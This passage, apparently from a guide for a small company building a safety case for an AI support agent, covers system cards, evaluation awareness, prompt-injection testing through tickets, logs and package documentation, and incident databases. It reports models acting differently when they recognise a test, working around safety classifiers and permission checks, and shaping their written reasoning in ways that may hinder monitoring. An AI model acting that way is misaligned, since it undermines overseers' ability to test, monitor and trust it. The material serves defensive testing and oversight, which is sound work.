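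Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural test. Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. A company that replays real tickets through its real harness partly avoids this problem, because the trial looks much more like ordinary work.

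Comparing labs is harder still. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in only one setting, using attacks OpenAI already knew. The card also gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed, where lower is better. A buyer who wants to compare the two labs' models needs an outside test that measures both the same way, such as Gray Swan's.

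The company can still use a system card in its safety case, but mostly as a source of warnings. A bad result in a similar setting is a good reason to add a control, while a good result is a weak reason to remove one. Cards are also useful for learning about behaviour too rare for a small company to measure. During internal use, for example, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, a rate so low that a test with 300 tickets could easily miss the behaviour.

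### What a small team has to do without

A company that rents a closed model can't examine the model's internal activity, and labs commonly return only a summary of its reasoning. The company then has to judge the agent by its tool calls, its refused requests and the code it proposes. Raw reasoning may become less useful for monitoring over time. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

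Cost is a more immediate problem. At five minutes per trial, an engineer would need 25 hours to check all 300, which costs $2,500 at $100 an hour. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Fable 5.1, and few small companies will spend $2,500 every three weeks. The company can stay on one version of the model while the supplier still offers it, and run the full set of trials only when it changes models. After a small change to the prompt, it could repeat the permission tests and try 60 fresh tickets. That takes five hours and, if nothing fails, shows that the failure rate is below about 5%. A failure rate that high would be acceptable for a short time only because the other controls limit the damage from each failure.

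Small teams also lack people. The World Economic Forum's guide gives roles to engineers, subject experts, supervisors, and legal, risk and compliance staff, and the support company may have three people for all of them. Combining most of these roles does little harm, but it is worth having one person build the agent and another accept its risks, even if the person accepting them needs an hour's explanation before signing.

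### Templates, tests and shared records

The company could start from the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile in the World Economic Forum's guide, which is the closest thing to a ready-made form. The profile records what one organisation allows an agent to do in one workflow, which a system card does not. Its seven sections cover the agent's purpose and limits, its working environment, its authority, the controls that enforce that authority, the test evidence, monitoring and changes, and sign-offs. If the support company also wanted the agent to handle refunds, it would need a second profile.

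The register of consequential events is probably the most useful part. For each action that could do serious harm, the company records whether the action can be reversed, what check comes first, who approves it and whom to call if something goes wrong. The profile also has "promotion gates", which set the evidence an agent needs before it gets more authority. For example, the company might let the agent merge corrections to its help pages after engineers have accepted 300 such corrections in a row without changes.

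The profile doesn't set failure rates or sample sizes, so each organisation still has to choose its own. A team could also fill in every section without explaining why the evidence is enough. The one-page safety case adds that explanation, so the two documents work well together.

A framework from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera is more helpful for the testing itself. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety depends on how models, tools and data interact, so a deployer has to test the model inside the workflow where it will run. They tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that writes research reports, in a sandbox. They inserted attacks at chosen points in its workflow and measured the effects at others.

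The support company could copy this on a small scale. It could put a malicious instruction in a ticket, then in a log entry, then in a software package's documentation, and check each time whether the model changed its plan, whether it requested a forbidden action and whether the gate refused. This would show which control stopped the attack. If only the gate did, the company knows that the attack would have succeeded had the gate failed.

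Ghosh and colleagues also published the records of 10,796 complete runs, with and without defences, which are a good source of realistic attacks to try. The attacks' success rates would be a poor guide for the support company, because they come from a different agent running 2025 models.

Common standards could eventually save each company from designing its own controls. The US standards institute NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards and open protocols for agents, and to support research on their security and identity. A standard for identity would help a cloud provider distinguish the support agent's requests from an engineer's. The World Economic Forum also expects its profile to need such standards before organisations can rely on each other's authorisations. Even with standards, the company would still have to decide which permissions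 its support agent needs.

Shared incident databases help deployers list what could go wrong, which is a different part of the safety case. The AI Incident Database's record of the Hugging Face attack, *Incident 1604*, collects 12 reports, including accounts from both companies, and has a dated timeline that an editor updates as new facts emerge. It also points to a similar incident, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images on outside sites. Before connecting a new tool, a deployer can spend half an hour searching for incidents that involved similar tools. The record doesn't set out the agents' permissions and controls in a way that deployers could compare across incidents, so it is more useful for finding dangers than for judging precautions.

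The database can also collect some of the small failures that nobody currently counts. It accepts "variants", cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, even if nobody has reported them elsewhere. If the support agent fails in a familiar way, the company can add its case in a few minutes. A report of a new kind of failure would be more useful to other deployers, but the database requires an outside source for those, so the company would have to publish an account first.
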